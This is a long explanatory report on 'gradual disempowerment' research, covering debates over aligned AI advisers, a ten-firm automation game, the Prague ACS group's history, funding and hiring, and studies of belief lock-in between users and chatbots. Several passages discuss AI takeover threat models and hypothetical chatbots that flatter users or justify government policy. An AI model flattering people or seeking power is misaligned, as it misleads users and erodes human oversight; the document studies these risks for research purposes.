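A comment under Greenblatt's post raises a problem of timing. While AI is still weak, people's results depend on their own skill and attention, so a company's legal department will use it better than a warehouse worker can. By the time AI is good enough for the worker's skill not to matter, it can also do her job, and her AI adviser has little left to bargain with on her behalf. Another commenter objected that the powerful are not a single bloc, and that rival factions would need allies. That is true, and rival elites have often courted ordinary people, but largely because ordinary people could work,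 fight or vote, and only the vote would clearly remain.

Kulveit and his co-authors recommended developing AI representatives in the original paper, and he still expects them to help somewhat. He thinks people would also need something like a state that is itself aligned with empowering its citizens. He admits that the effect of unequal AI on bargaining "is not clear", because nobody has a good theory of it.

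Much of the dispute depends on what "solving alignment" includes. An AI company would ordinarily count it as success if its models did what customers asked, and it could then sell the best model to the highest bidder. For the objection to hold, everyone would also need a roughly competitive AI representative, and someone would have to pay for it, while people still had influence to protect. Greenblatt's own plan relies on regulation or a new industry norm to achieve this, so even if he is right, alignment teams could not solve the problem alone.

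### Ten firms and a bargain

Loyal advice can also fail when every adviser gives it correctly. In a simple example, ten firms of equal size have owners who would all rather live in an economy run by people. Each firm can keep its human staff or automate. If nobody automates, each owner scores 10 points a year. Automating gains a firm's owner 3 points through lower costs and a larger market share. But each firm that automates also lowers the score of all ten owners, including its own, by 1 point, because fewer people earn wages to spend and the economy moves further from the one the owners want.

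| Other firms that automate | Owner's score if the firm keeps its staff | Owner's score if the firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |

Automating earns an owner 2 more points than keeping her staff, whatever the other firms do. Ten truthful and loyal advisers would therefore each recommend it, and every owner would end up with 3 points instead of 10. Even if the advisers predicted this outcome exactly, it would not help an owner acting alone, because she would get only 1 point if she kept her staff while the others automated.

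As with the two rival states, the owners have one way out if they face the same choice every year. If they all threaten to automate permanently as soon as one firm does, any owner who weights next year's score at least 2/9 as much as this year's does better by keeping the staff. But a single misunderstanding would lead them all to automate permanently.

AI delegates that could make binding agreements would do better. They could agree that all ten firms will keep their staff and that any firm that automates will pay a fine of 3 points. An owner who broke the agreement would get 12 − 3 = 9 points, less than the 10 she would get by keeping it. The total score would rise from 30 to 100. This is an example of Coasian bargaining, named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain without cost will make any deal that benefits them all. Douglas thinks that aligned delegates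 able to bargain like this would greatly weaken many, but not all, of the dynamics behind AI risk.

Getting all ten firms to sign is harder. If nine sign and one stays out and automates, the outsider scores 12 and the others 9 each. The nine could each give it a quarter of a point to join, which would leave it with 12.25 and them with 9.75 each. But then every firm would want to be the one that receives the points, and a clever delegate might publicly commit to refusing before the others could. If *m* firms keep their staff, each of them scores *m*, so the agreement beats universal automation only while at least four stay in. More capable delegates would be better at both finding a deal and holding out for more.

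The ten firms would also have to trust one another. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes why this would be difficult for rival states: one state's AI could verify a promise made by another's only by inspecting that AI's training data and code. The second state would refuse, for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets. Firms in one country can at least go to court, but even there, an inspector can easily count a firm's employees and may still struggle to tell whether they make any decisions.

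An eleventh firm would cause more trouble, especially if its owner didn't care who ran the economy. Such a firm would gain 3 points from automating and lose nothing its owner valued. The ten could pay it to stay out of the market, but the payments would attract a twelfth firm.

The employees have no part in this agreement. They keep their jobs only because the employers in the example prefer a human-run economy. Without that preference, the same delegates would negotiate just as loyally for rapid automation. Employees could send their own delegates and offer to work for less. But if a machine cost less than a person needs to live on, any wage low enough to save their jobs would be too low to support them.

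### Where preferences come from

Suppose all ten firms do sign. Over the next twenty years, their owners spend more of their time with AI systems, read news that AI writes and meet fewer people through work. They come to care less about who runs the economy, so each firm that automates now lowers every owner's score by 0.2 points instead of 1. If all ten automate, each owner scores 10 − 2 + 3 = 11, which is better than 10. The delegates, who have served their owners faithfully throughout, cancel the agreement unanimously, and the human-run economy ends.

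Kulveit says the weak point of almost all purely economic solutions is that they take human preferences as given and ignore where they come from. Douglas adds that even without giving anyone a competitive advantage, technology can act like some drugs, which strengthen one drive in a person at the expense of the rest of her life. He also notes that healthy democracies depend on citizens who want constitutions and law enforcement, and that the surrounding institutions partly produce those wants.

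Greenblatt anticipated some of this. His advisers would tell a person when she seemed to be making a mistake by her own standards, or when she might change her mind on reflection. That would help someone becoming addicted to a chatbot, since she could recognize the harm once her adviser pointed it out. It would help less with a slow change she approved of at every stage. An adviser that resisted such a change would have to treat her earlier values as the real ones, and she might reasonably object.

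*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues, more hopefully, that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, others will copy those who flourish, and the culture will correct itself. This seems plausible for harms that affect only some people, such as addictive feeds. But if everyone changed together, there would be no unaffected people left to compare with.

The notes then present the opposing argument, which they call "more convincing than expected". Even if companies knew how to build truthful AI, customers might prefer systems that flattered them, and governments might prefer systems that justified their policies. Those who wanted the truth could become a small minority whose warnings sounded like insults. The first step of the objection would then fail, because people would no longer find out that they were losing influence. The notes still describe this outcome as unlikely, because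 users can check many of an AI's answers and companies have strong reasons to want the truth for themselves.

### Would it be so bad?

Another objection is that even if people do lose relative power, they may not be worse off. Many aristocrats who lost power to entrepreneurs still lived more comfortably than their ancestors, because a growing economy allowed both groups to gain. Most other people became much better off, and few now regret the change. People might likewise lose relative power to AI systems but still live well on their property and trade peacefully with the AI systems.

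This objection also has a moral side. If some AI systems turn out to have experiences and interests of their own, reserving all power for humans may resemble aristocrats claiming a right to rule by birth. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also describes people as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

The analogy between displaced aristocrats and people outcompeted by AI is weaker than it looks. The entrepreneurs who displaced the aristocrats needed the same food, air and physical safety, so laws that protected a factory owner from murder and theft also protected a duke. AI systems might need enforceable contracts but have no use for farmland or clean water. A duke's grandchildren could also take jobs in the new economy and vote in its elections, while people outcompeted at every task could not fall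 back on work. And although the British aristocracy kept most of its comforts for a long time, many French and Russian aristocrats lost their land, and some lost their lives.

Trade does not settle the matter either, since people would have only their property to offer. The analogy therefore offers some reassurance about relative disempowerment, provided that the law protects that property, but very little about absolute disempowerment. Separately, if AI systems have interests, people might have good reason to share power with them, but that choice should be deliberate, and competition would not ensure that it was made carefully. Douglas considers whether AI should succeed humanity a moral question outside the paper's scope, but he includes the fairly bloodless fall of the British aristocracy among the historical cases he would like someone to study.

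### What evidence would help

The question about unequal representatives is the easiest to test. Researchers could have two AI delegates divide a sum of money, give one more computing power than the other, and see how the split changes as the gap grows. If the weaker delegate still got nearly half, Greenblatt's position would look much stronger. If its share shrank steadily, that would support Kulveit's position. The ACS group tried to study AI bargaining experimentally, but Kulveit reported that it had to cut the work to almost nothing because it could not fund the engineering and computing.

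Experiments with ten or more parties would be even more useful. It is unclear whether smarter delegates would escape a collective trap more easily or mainly get better at exploiting one another. If agreements became more common and lasted longer as the models improved, even when newcomers could join the market, the ten-firm example would be much less convincing. Two rival states using AI to verify and keep an agreement that required sacrifices would be still stronger evidence.

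Those who think aligned AI would not remove the problem need a convincing case of people losing control despite understanding what was happening. A commenter on Kulveit's reply asked why a company would ever do something catastrophic for its own shareholders. A good answer would be a company whose owners wanted to stay in charge and were not deceived, but still knowingly lost control because of competitive pressure. The market for AI advisers will also provide evidence. If the models available to ordinary people fell further behind those that companies and governments use, or if customers kept choosing flattery over accurate warnings, that would count against the view that aligned AI would remove the problem.

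Changes in what people want will be much harder to study. Researchers could give one group advisers trained to protect its long-term interests, give another group ordinary chatbots, and compare their values after several years. But they would have no neutral way to tell corruption from learning, so the two sides could interpret the same results differently.

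## The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague

The Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) began in 2022, more than two years before two of its members helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment. It belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University, a small institute whose experts include statistical physicists, evolutionary biologists and cultural anthropologists. Jan Kulveit, a co-founder, and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed the core of the group, and Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech were its first collaborators. The group had to cut its experiments on AI bargaining for lack of money.

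Kulveit trained as a physicist. According to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, he took his doctorate at Charles University and then worked on AI alignment and existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He also co-founded a project that modeled the covid pandemic, and he has advised several governments and the World Health Organization.

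ACS set out to do conceptual work on agency, meaning what it takes for something to have goals and act on them, and on how AI would fit into the complex systems people already live in. Support from a nonprofit lets the university group pay competitive salaries. The university gives it access to specialists in other fields, and students can earn a master's or doctorate by working on its questions. The founders also expected academic critics to hold them to good standards.

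### One boundary at a time

The group started from the idea of an "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such interfaces exist between an AI system and the company that builds it, between that company and the government that regulates it, and between the government and its citizens. Each has its own alignment problem, because one side wants something from the other and cannot be sure of getting it.

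Most researchers choose one interface and leave out the rest of the world. For example, they may try to align the first powerful AI with its creators and assume that it will then take care of problems such as politics. This is reasonable if the problems at different interfaces are mostly independent. ACS thought there was a significant chance that they interact strongly, and it expected that an AI good at modeling and persuading people would cause trouble well beyond the laboratory that built it.

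Suppose a company builds such a system and it does exactly what customers ask, which solves the problem at the company's own interface with the AI. A political party rents the system to talk to undecided voters, and wins. The new government owes its victory partly to the product and relaxes the rules for testing it. The company then rushes the training of the next version, checks it less, and can no longer be sure it will do what customers ask. Although the first version obeyed everyone entitled to give it orders, its success at one interface damaged two others and eventually the first.

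This shows how solving one problem in isolation could fail, but not how often it would. ACS presented strong interaction as a bet and did not estimate how large the interaction is.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest researchers to warn that AI could kill everyone, thought the picture was misleading. He replied in 2022 that the interface between developers and a single AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other. He thought that drawing it alongside the interface between governments and AI companies made two very different problems look alike.

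Yudkowsky gave the example of an employee who sells an AI laboratory's code to China, which then destroys the world with it. The laboratory would need much better security to prevent this, but security would not help it build a powerful AI that doesn't destroy the world, and he thought nobody had a plan for that. He suspected that people who could make no progress on this problem were moving to easier ones, such as getting humans to cooperate, and then drawing a neat diagram to suggest a connection. He thought work on governance might still put the world in a better position to use a technical breakthrough, provided that the people doing it admitted they could not succeed without one.

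Kulveit answered that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about something more basic. He wrote that Yudkowsky imagines a sharp line between AI systems too weak to help with alignment and systems that are strong enough to help but would kill everyone by default. Kulveit expects change to be mostly continuous. If researchers get some of the tools for inspecting and overseeing AI right, they may see the danger growing and slow down in time. If capabilities rise steadily, even the most powerful AI system will for a long time be much weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would fight back against a takeover.

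He concluded from this that weaker systems would change politics, relations between states and people's private lives long before any AI could take over. A plan that assumed politics would stay roughly the same until powerful AI arrived would therefore rest on a false assumption. He accepted that Yudkowsky's scenario was possible but thought it more likely that a strange political period would come first. He wanted a mathematical theory for that period. To show how useful one could be, he cited the theory of mutually assured destruction, which he credits with helping to prevent nuclear war.

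Two readers doubted that continuity was the real issue. One shared Yudkowsky's reaction and did not think it depended on sudden jumps. The other complained that Kulveit had combined several assumptions that could be true or false separately. Their doubts were reasonable, because steady progress can have sudden consequences when it crosses a threshold.

Kulveit's follow-up was stronger than his first answer. He asked whether companies and states would hand important parts of their thinking to AI, and whether AI systems inside companies such as OpenAI would do much of the alignment work. He also asked whether it would matter to the technical problem if 300 people worked on it or 30,000. A reader who expects these things to matter already accepts that the interfaces affect one another, whatever she believes about jumps. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's claim about difficulty, because politics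 could influence how many people work on the technical problem and they could all still fail to solve it.

If Kulveit is right, there will be a period in which no AI can take over but companies and governments already rely on AI for much of their work. People could gradually lose influence over these institutions during that period. Yudkowsky's position implies that an AI will probably kill everyone before there is time for this to happen.

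Another participant defended the wider view without relying on continuity. This participant argued that researchers who study only developers and one AI work with a rough idea of success, namely not losing right away, but that humanity might approve every step along a path and still arrive at a future that people today would find repugnant. An example would be the ten owners, whose preferences changed over twenty years and led them to cancel their own agreement. Someone who looks only for an AI that disobeys its developers would miss this change.

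### A state made of citizens

ACS's early work connects to gradual disempowerment most directly through hierarchical agency, the study of agents made of other agents. A company consists of employees and a state consists of citizens, but it is often useful to treat the company or state as having its own goals. Game theory mostly describes agents on the same level, such as two firms or two states. ACS calls this "horizontal" and wants an equally good "vertical" theory of how a whole and its parts influence each other.

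Such a theory would have to cover cases like a republic of five citizens, where the constitution limits the president to two terms and a majority of the citizens can change it.

First, the citizens shape the state. They elect the president, and when she proposes to abolish the limit, they reject the proposal by three votes to two. Social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision, describes this step well.

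Second, the state shapes the citizens. The government runs the school and the newspaper, and over the next few years both praise the president as the only person who can keep the country safe. One citizen changes his mind, and the proposal now passes by three votes to two. Nobody has broken the voting rule, and each result has matched what most citizens wanted at the time. Social choice theory usually takes people's preferences as given, so it can't be used to identify what has gone wrong.

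Third, the constitution can prevent the state from using its influence over citizens to weaken their influence over it. It might guarantee an independent newspaper, or require two votes ten years apart before anyone can lift the limit. A vertical theory would help explain which protections last and when a state becomes strong enough to remove them. It would also have to distinguish ordinary education from manipulation, since every school changes what its pupils want.

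So far, the president has needed her citizens for their work as well as their votes. A teacher can quietly leave out the lesson about the president, and a police officer can refuse to arrest the newspaper editor. These refusals limit how far the state can reshape its citizens, though the constitution doesn't mention them.

If the government of a state with five citizens buys AI systems that teach, write the newspaper and patrol the streets, the constitution stays the same and all five citizens can still vote. But the state no longer needs any citizen's help to influence the others, and the citizens can influence the state only by voting. The state is still an agent, and perhaps a more effective one because the AI systems don't object, but its citizens matter less to it. In this example, gradual disempowerment is a change in the relation between a whole and its parts.

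By 2022, ACS had observed that large organizations are often much more powerful than individual people, and it expected this to remain true even if machines gradually replaced the humans inside them. It had not yet worked out why organizations served people in the first place. The 2025 paper attributed this to organizations' need for human work and cooperation.

The theory was still a goal in 2022. One reader pointed out that economists already use game theory to study how firms deal with their employees, managers and contractors, and have found few simple solutions. ACS knew of partial answers in economics, sociology and political science, but thought existing models were too narrow. For example, it noted that models of a market and its traders let each influence the other, but allow only a few kinds of interaction. A more general theory might have to give up much of the precision that makes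 those models useful. Without a general theory, though, nobody can use the story of the republic to work out how many teachers a state must replace before the citizens' votes stop being enough.

### Divided people and crowds of machines

The group's other two early projects also studied this relation. One dealt with people whose wishes conflict. ACS represented a person as a system *H* whose parts, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, share a picture of the world but want different things. A rule Σ, such as voting, combines their wishes into a decision. An alignment method *f* takes the whole system as input and should produce an AI, *A* = *f*(*H*), that serves it.

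Serving a divided person can mean several things. Suppose part of a woman wants to write a novel and part of her wants a promotion. Her AI could follow whichever part gave the latest instruction, look for a compromise, or serve the wishes she would have after careful thought. Each choice could lead to a very different life. She would also be easier to serve if she were less divided, so even an AI that seemed well aligned might have a reason to make her more consistent. The same concern applies to a state, which is easier to govern if all its citizens want the same thing.

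The other project considered many AI services of different strengths, none able to take over. ACS wanted to know which kinds of system would survive in that environment, and whether patterns could emerge that pursued goals nobody had given them. For example, if one service wrote headlines, a second chose which ones people saw and a third sold the advertising, the three together might promote anger even though none had that aim. Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar claim about whole economies and cultures. ACS listed work by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on many people dealing with many AI systems among the research closest to its own, and Krueger became a co-author of the 2025 paper.

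### The 2025 hiring round

By October 2025 the group was advertising for a Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow, a "polymath" who could reason about how civilizations change (Kulveit, 2025, *ACS is hiring*). The fellow would have a lot of freedom and might build economic models, develop theory about many interacting agents or study history.

The same post advertised two other kinds of research job. An "LLM Psychology & Sociology Researcher" would study large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This would include studying whether LLMs can report on their own internal states, how they behave toward one another, and how ideologies spread among them. An "AI Psychology & Agent Foundations ML Researcher" would turn such ideas into machine-learning experiments, for example by examining a model's internal workings or training it further.

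All the positions were full-time, in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, with contracts of one to two years and pay of $80,000 to $300,000. The LLM jobs had some bearing on gradual disempowerment. If experiments showed that ideologies spread easily from one AI to another, that would support the worry that ideas could flourish without being useful to any human. Such experiments would also interest someone who cared only about how chatbots behave.

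Kulveit gave applicants several reasons not to apply. The job has no regular hours, no nice office and no manager who says what to do. It also involves a lot of travel. ACS told one applicant that the travel was mostly to conferences and research retreats and mostly planned in advance. The topics can be psychologically hard, since they require "staring into the abyss directly". Some also lack good feedback loops, so researchers may not be able to tell whether they are making progress.

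The last reason is particularly serious for the new fellow, whose contract lasts two years at most. An engineer can test within weeks whether a change makes a model more honest, but a fellow who predicts that a government will stop listening to its citizens once it has automated its tax office may have to wait decades to learn whether the prediction was right. Historical cases and small experiments can provide earlier feedback, but only if they resemble the future closely enough.

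Kulveit listed the importance of the questions and the freedom to express views in public among the attractions of working at ACS. He also claimed that ACS members forecast better than typical superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. He wrote that some evidence for this is public, but that the group spends little time on forecasts for outsiders. Applicants could therefore have checked only part of the claim.

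### One main donor

ACS started with full funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other sources. The fund organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and sometimes for other donors. Its evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate how much good each applicant would do with additional money. Software combines these estimates into suggested amounts, which Tallinn can adjust.

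The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists no grant to ACS. For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $231,500 for ACS through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program that Tallinn also financed, and $12,000 through its own process. The total fell to $64,000 in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), then rose to $706,000 in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

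| Grant round | Amount for ACS | Conditions and sources |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $243,500 | $231,500 through Lightspeed Grants, $12,000 through the fund itself |
| 2024 | $64,000 | $40,000 of it awarded early, before the round ended |
| 2025 | $706,000 | $306,000 of it payable only to match outside donations |

These three rounds total $1,013,500, about 70% of it from 2025. The total excludes a $27,000 Lightspeed grant titled "Acs Base Rate Forecast", because the 2023 announcement doesn't identify the recipient. The later figures are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may never become grants. Epistea, a Czech nonprofit, receives the money on the group's behalf.

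The announcement doesn't explain why individual applicants received what they did, so it is unclear whether the January 2025 paper led to the elevenfold increase. The timing fits, and a larger budget for the whole round explains only part of the increase, since the fund's total recommendations for all applicants rose much less, from $19 million to $34 million. But the grant is for "general support", so ACS can spend it on any of its projects. The 2024 amount was also unusually low, and compared with 2023 the increase is about threefold.

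Very few people were behind the increase. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its evaluators, called Recommenders, into three tracks, and the three Recommenders on its Freedom Track accounted for $689,000 of the $706,000. Two of them, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, had also served on that track in 2024, when it recommended $12,000. The Main Track added $17,000, and the Fairness Track nothing. The fund also calculates what an average of all the Recommenders would give, and for ACS in 2025 that came to zero. The fund says its process generally favors projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, rather than ones that excite all of them. This helps unusual research get started, but it also means that ACS's income from the fund could fall sharply if one or two people changed their minds.

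Some of the evaluators were also among the few researchers who write about gradual disempowerment. Deger Turan, a co-author of the 2025 paper, was on the Main Track in 2024, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, was on the Fairness Track in 2025. Neither track recommended anything for ACS in those rounds.

The unconditional part of the 2025 amount is $400,000. At the salaries in the hiring post, that would pay five researchers at the bottom of the range for a year, or one at the top with $100,000 left over, before travel and computing costs. Hiring several experienced people for two years would require the matching donations, other funding, or both.

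### How much of the work concerns gradual disempowerment

Before 2025, most of the group's research was on other subjects. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 interview with Filan, Kulveit discussed active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can correct the prediction or change the world to match it. A person who expects to be holding a cup of tea can reach out and pick one up. "Predictive Minds", an earlier paper by Kulveit and his co-authors, compared LLMs with this account of the brain. It concluded that LLMs do act on the world, because people post and use what the models write, but that they learn from the effects slowly or not at all.

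Some of that research is relevant to gradual disempowerment. The spread of the Sydney persona into later models is a slow loop of this kind, and "Predictive Minds" discusses what would happen if such loops became faster. But Kulveit told Filan that his larger hope was for something like a physics of intelligent systems, which would improve the chances of aligning AI in general.

In 2025 the group's work on gradual disempowerment included the original paper, the shorter conference version and Kulveit's reply to Greenblatt about AI representatives. Four of the original paper's six authors came from other organizations. The group's publications don't cover all of its work, because it generally does not publish ideas that would mainly make AI more capable.

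The university describes the group's purpose even more broadly. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* presents research on advanced AI systems, how they interact with people, and models of AI risk, using methods from machine learning, information theory and ecology. It does not mention gradual disempowerment. In December 2025 it listed six contributors: Kulveit as coordinator, Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Ammann and Marek Hudík. Of these, Kulveit and Ammann had worked on the 2025 paper.

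The page lists none of the six as the Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow. This is weak evidence about whether ACS filled the position, since only about two months had passed since the hiring post, and an institute in Prague might not list someone who works in London or California.

Gradual disempowerment is one part of ACS's research. The work comes directly from the group's founding ideas about states, companies and the people inside them, but it has had a smaller place in the group's plans than the study of AI models. Two of the three kinds of job in the 2025 hiring round concerned the models, and ACS told an applicant that it expected close teamwork on LLM psychology and looser connections to the work on gradual disempowerment. The group was small enough that anyone could join either discussion, but the new fellow on gradual disempowerment would have had more freedom than the other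 recruits and fewer colleagues working on the same question.

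## Turning the argument into research projects

A research fellow on a two-year contract could test whether people who write with the same chatbot start to write more alike within a year. The answer would bear on whether people will permanently lose influence, a question she could not settle during the contract.

To become a research program, an argument needs questions that researchers can answer, methods for answering them, and results that build on one another. Some possible answers must also count against the argument, because otherwise research can only illustrate it. A researcher could answer the chatbot question by comparing two groups of writers, and if she found no difference, the worry about culture would look weaker. Others could build on her result if they could reuse her measure or explain what she found.

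### Douglas's list

Raymond Douglas published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* on 29 May 2025, four months after the original paper. He described the projects he would pursue if he had far more time, and thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He also promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent to him, and had received seven by his last edit. This is a small sign of early interest, but not evidence that any of the seven people finished a project.

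Several projects need mostly careful thought. One is to work out how gradual disempowerment would interact with other AI risks, such as coups and misaligned AI, which the original argument holds fixed. Researchers would play out scenarios while varying the speed and strength of each danger. Douglas guesses that a single national AI laboratory would reduce racing and misuse but might make a coup easier and weaken citizens. A finished result would show which dangers each policy reduces or worsens, and under what assumptions. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) addresses a related question, and four of the original six authors mentored the work.

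Another project is to answer the counterarguments. Douglas wanted someone to build the best version of each and list the extra assumptions it needs. One objection is that prosperity will grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share fell from 90% to 20%, they would have more than twice as much as before, as long as land and food prices had not risen just as much. The work would be finished when both sides accepted the list of assumptions as fair. Tom Davidson's rough notes on the thesis and Jedlička's critique each do part of this work.

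Douglas's own main focus was describing futures that are both good and feasible. The method is to picture one in detail and work back to what would have to be true in two or three years. Such a future might keep some of society running at "human speed" or have no AGI at all. A finished description would be specific enough that a critic could point to the step that fails.

The first social science projects concern institutions. Douglas complained that many models assume property rights will hold. He wanted researchers to study when property, money and legal rights have broken down, and to build models in which they can break down. A good result would state the conditions under which a government that no longer needs workers still gains by honoring their pensions. He also proposed case studies of power changing hands, including Japan's Meiji Restoration, the East India Company's rule in India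 and the spread of the printing press. Each case study would offer an explanation that can be tested on other cases. For example, if Norway stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before it found oil, other countries that had strong institutions before finding oil should have stayed democratic too.

Douglas also asked for indicators of lost influence and for policies that respond to them. Researchers would have to decide what to count and how to estimate it, and governments could use the resulting measures. Douglas expected rules against disempowerment to fail in the long term but thought them crucial in the short term.

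A more technical project is to simulate societies of AI agents. Researchers can now have hundreds of agents interact, and Douglas wanted to know which ideas spread among them and whether groups can escape a bad situation that no member can leave alone, like that of the ten firms that all automate against their owners' wishes. An experiment might show how the rate of escape changes as models improve. He also wanted a formal theory of wholes and parts, which ACS had been seeking since 2022. One sign of success would be an explanation of why the United States Constitution does not lead to centralized power. His best guess was that people would have to wait for early aligned AI to produce such a theory.

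The last project is to develop AI that complements people instead of replacing them. Douglas proposed benchmarks that score a person and an AI as a team, which would give companies a target. Such tests are expensive because they need real users. It is also harder to train a model to ask a question at the right moment than to look as if it has done the job. Greenblatt doubted the benefit, and another commenter objected that most of the profit would come from removing people.

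### What users and chatbots learn from each other

The most developed work on any of these subjects is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which concerns culture. The list did not prompt it, since Qiu, He and colleagues had already presented an early version at a workshop that spring. The paper proposes that chatbots learn beliefs from people and repeat them, which makes people hold those beliefs more firmly, and that the next chatbots then learn from those people. As a result, the whole population could become confident of something false.

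Their mathematical model shows how this could happen even if everyone keeps collecting honest evidence. Suppose a hundred villagers measure the depth of a lake every day and consult one AI adviser, which combines all their beliefs. Each villager treats the adviser as an independent source, but its answer already includes her own measurements, so she counts them twice. The adviser then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

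Let *N* be the number of villagers plus the adviser. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives each villager's belief, and λ₂ the weight each villager gives the adviser's, where 1 means as much as her own. Each time confidence travels from the adviser to the villagers and back, the loop multiplies it by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If both weights are 0.2, this comes to 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. The echo then quadruples on every trip while new measurements add only a steady amount, so early errors outweigh them. If both weights are 0.05, the result is 0.25, which is below the critical value of 1, so the echo fades and the villagers eventually learn the true depth.

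Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since a hundred people need weights only slightly above 0.1. But they note that people trust each member of a larger group less. If the adviser simply averages its users, it gives each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), and the product is just λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the adviser more than they trust themselves. The theorem also does not establish how far from the truth they would end up.

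The team next simulated the loop with 100 agents running on a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from Reddit on four questions, such as whether history should judge the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg harshly for not retiring earlier. In each round they consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarizing the agents' views. On every question the group ended near one extreme. On the Ginsburg question, for example, the agents began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

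The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so their eventual agreement is unsurprising. The drift toward an extreme is more interesting, because plain averaging would have left them in the middle.

The third part used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the ideas in these conversations in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches, and measured how widely users' messages spread across it. They focused on the 2.5% of ideas most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. They predicted that this variety would decline over time, and that the trend would bend downward whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sharp bend on the day of a switch suggests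 the switch caused it.

The results were mixed. The variety of value-laden ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches, but other measures were less clear for one switch. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed toward less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

Even if a drop is real, its cause would still be unclear. A new version of a chatbot might be better at a few tasks, so that people bring it a narrower range of requests without changing any belief. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not certain why the drops occur. They suggest an experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, which would distinguish this explanation from a change in users' beliefs.

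### Work that continues from the loop

Two of the same researchers helped to answer a question the study raises, which is how an AI system could tell what a person prefers from what a bias makes her choose. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that watching her choices may never be enough. Suppose a diner remembers half of her bad meals as good ones. If a restaurant serves her a good meal 60% of the time, she will think it does so 80% of the time. Another diner has a perfect memory and eats at a restaurant that does serve good meals 80% of the time. If both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, an observer who sees only their choices can only guess which of them is biased.

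An observer who can interfere may be better able to detect confirmation bias. If the observer arranges for a diner's favorite restaurant to serve several bad meals in a row, an unbiased diner will stop going, while one with confirmation bias will explain the meals away and keep coming back. The test can fail for biases that do not depend on what the person already believes. It also creates a difficult choice for anyone who wants AI to protect people's own preferences, because the AI would first have to give them bad experiences on purpose. Biechy and colleagues also describe a gentler version of the test that never overrides the person's choices.

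Other work deals with the double counting itself. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes how to train models to give less weight to reports that repeat earlier ones. In a simulation, an AI's report came back through one to three people who added no evidence. Training reduced three measures of drift and error by 65% to 77% in one family of models and by 79% to 91% in another. Nobody has yet shown that the training works with real people.

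Linguists can measure change more easily than researchers who study beliefs, because they can count words. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) predicts that when a new model version starts to favor a certain phrase, people exposed to the model will use it more after a delay. The prediction would be wrong if people consistently changed first, or if exposed people did not change at all. Testing which changes first addresses a weakness of the WildChat study, which could not establish whether models were influencing people or people were influencing models.

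Researchers also disagree about personalized chatbots. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a model and simulations to show that a shared assistant makes people write more alike, and that personal assistants can preserve more variety. Qiu and colleagues expect personalization only to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, because people can be confidently wrong in different ways, so researchers need to measure accuracy as well as variety.

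### A billion agents, or three

Simulated societies have grown to as many as a billion agents. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports experiments with agents that differ in age, income and education. In one, each agent decided how much money to entrust to another, and younger agents consistently sent more. In another, agents tried to persuade others that the Earth is flat, and richer and better-educated agents succeeded more often. For the billion-agent run, the researchers replaced the language model with a much smaller network, so the extra agents add little evidence about how people behave.

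Even agents that run on full language models may be poor substitutes for people. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares agents' chatroom conversations with human ones on features such as mood and how long a topic lasts, and warns that the differences could mislead researchers about society. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses before field experiments. Simulation tools are also improving. *WhatIf* (2026) lets policy experts steer a simulation while it runs, which is close to the easy infrastructure Douglas wanted.

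This doubt applies only to agents that simulate people. Douglas was also interested in how AI systems treat one another, which researchers can study by observing the agents directly. Such experiments would be most relevant to the dispute over aligned advisers, but much recent work has focused on imitating humans.

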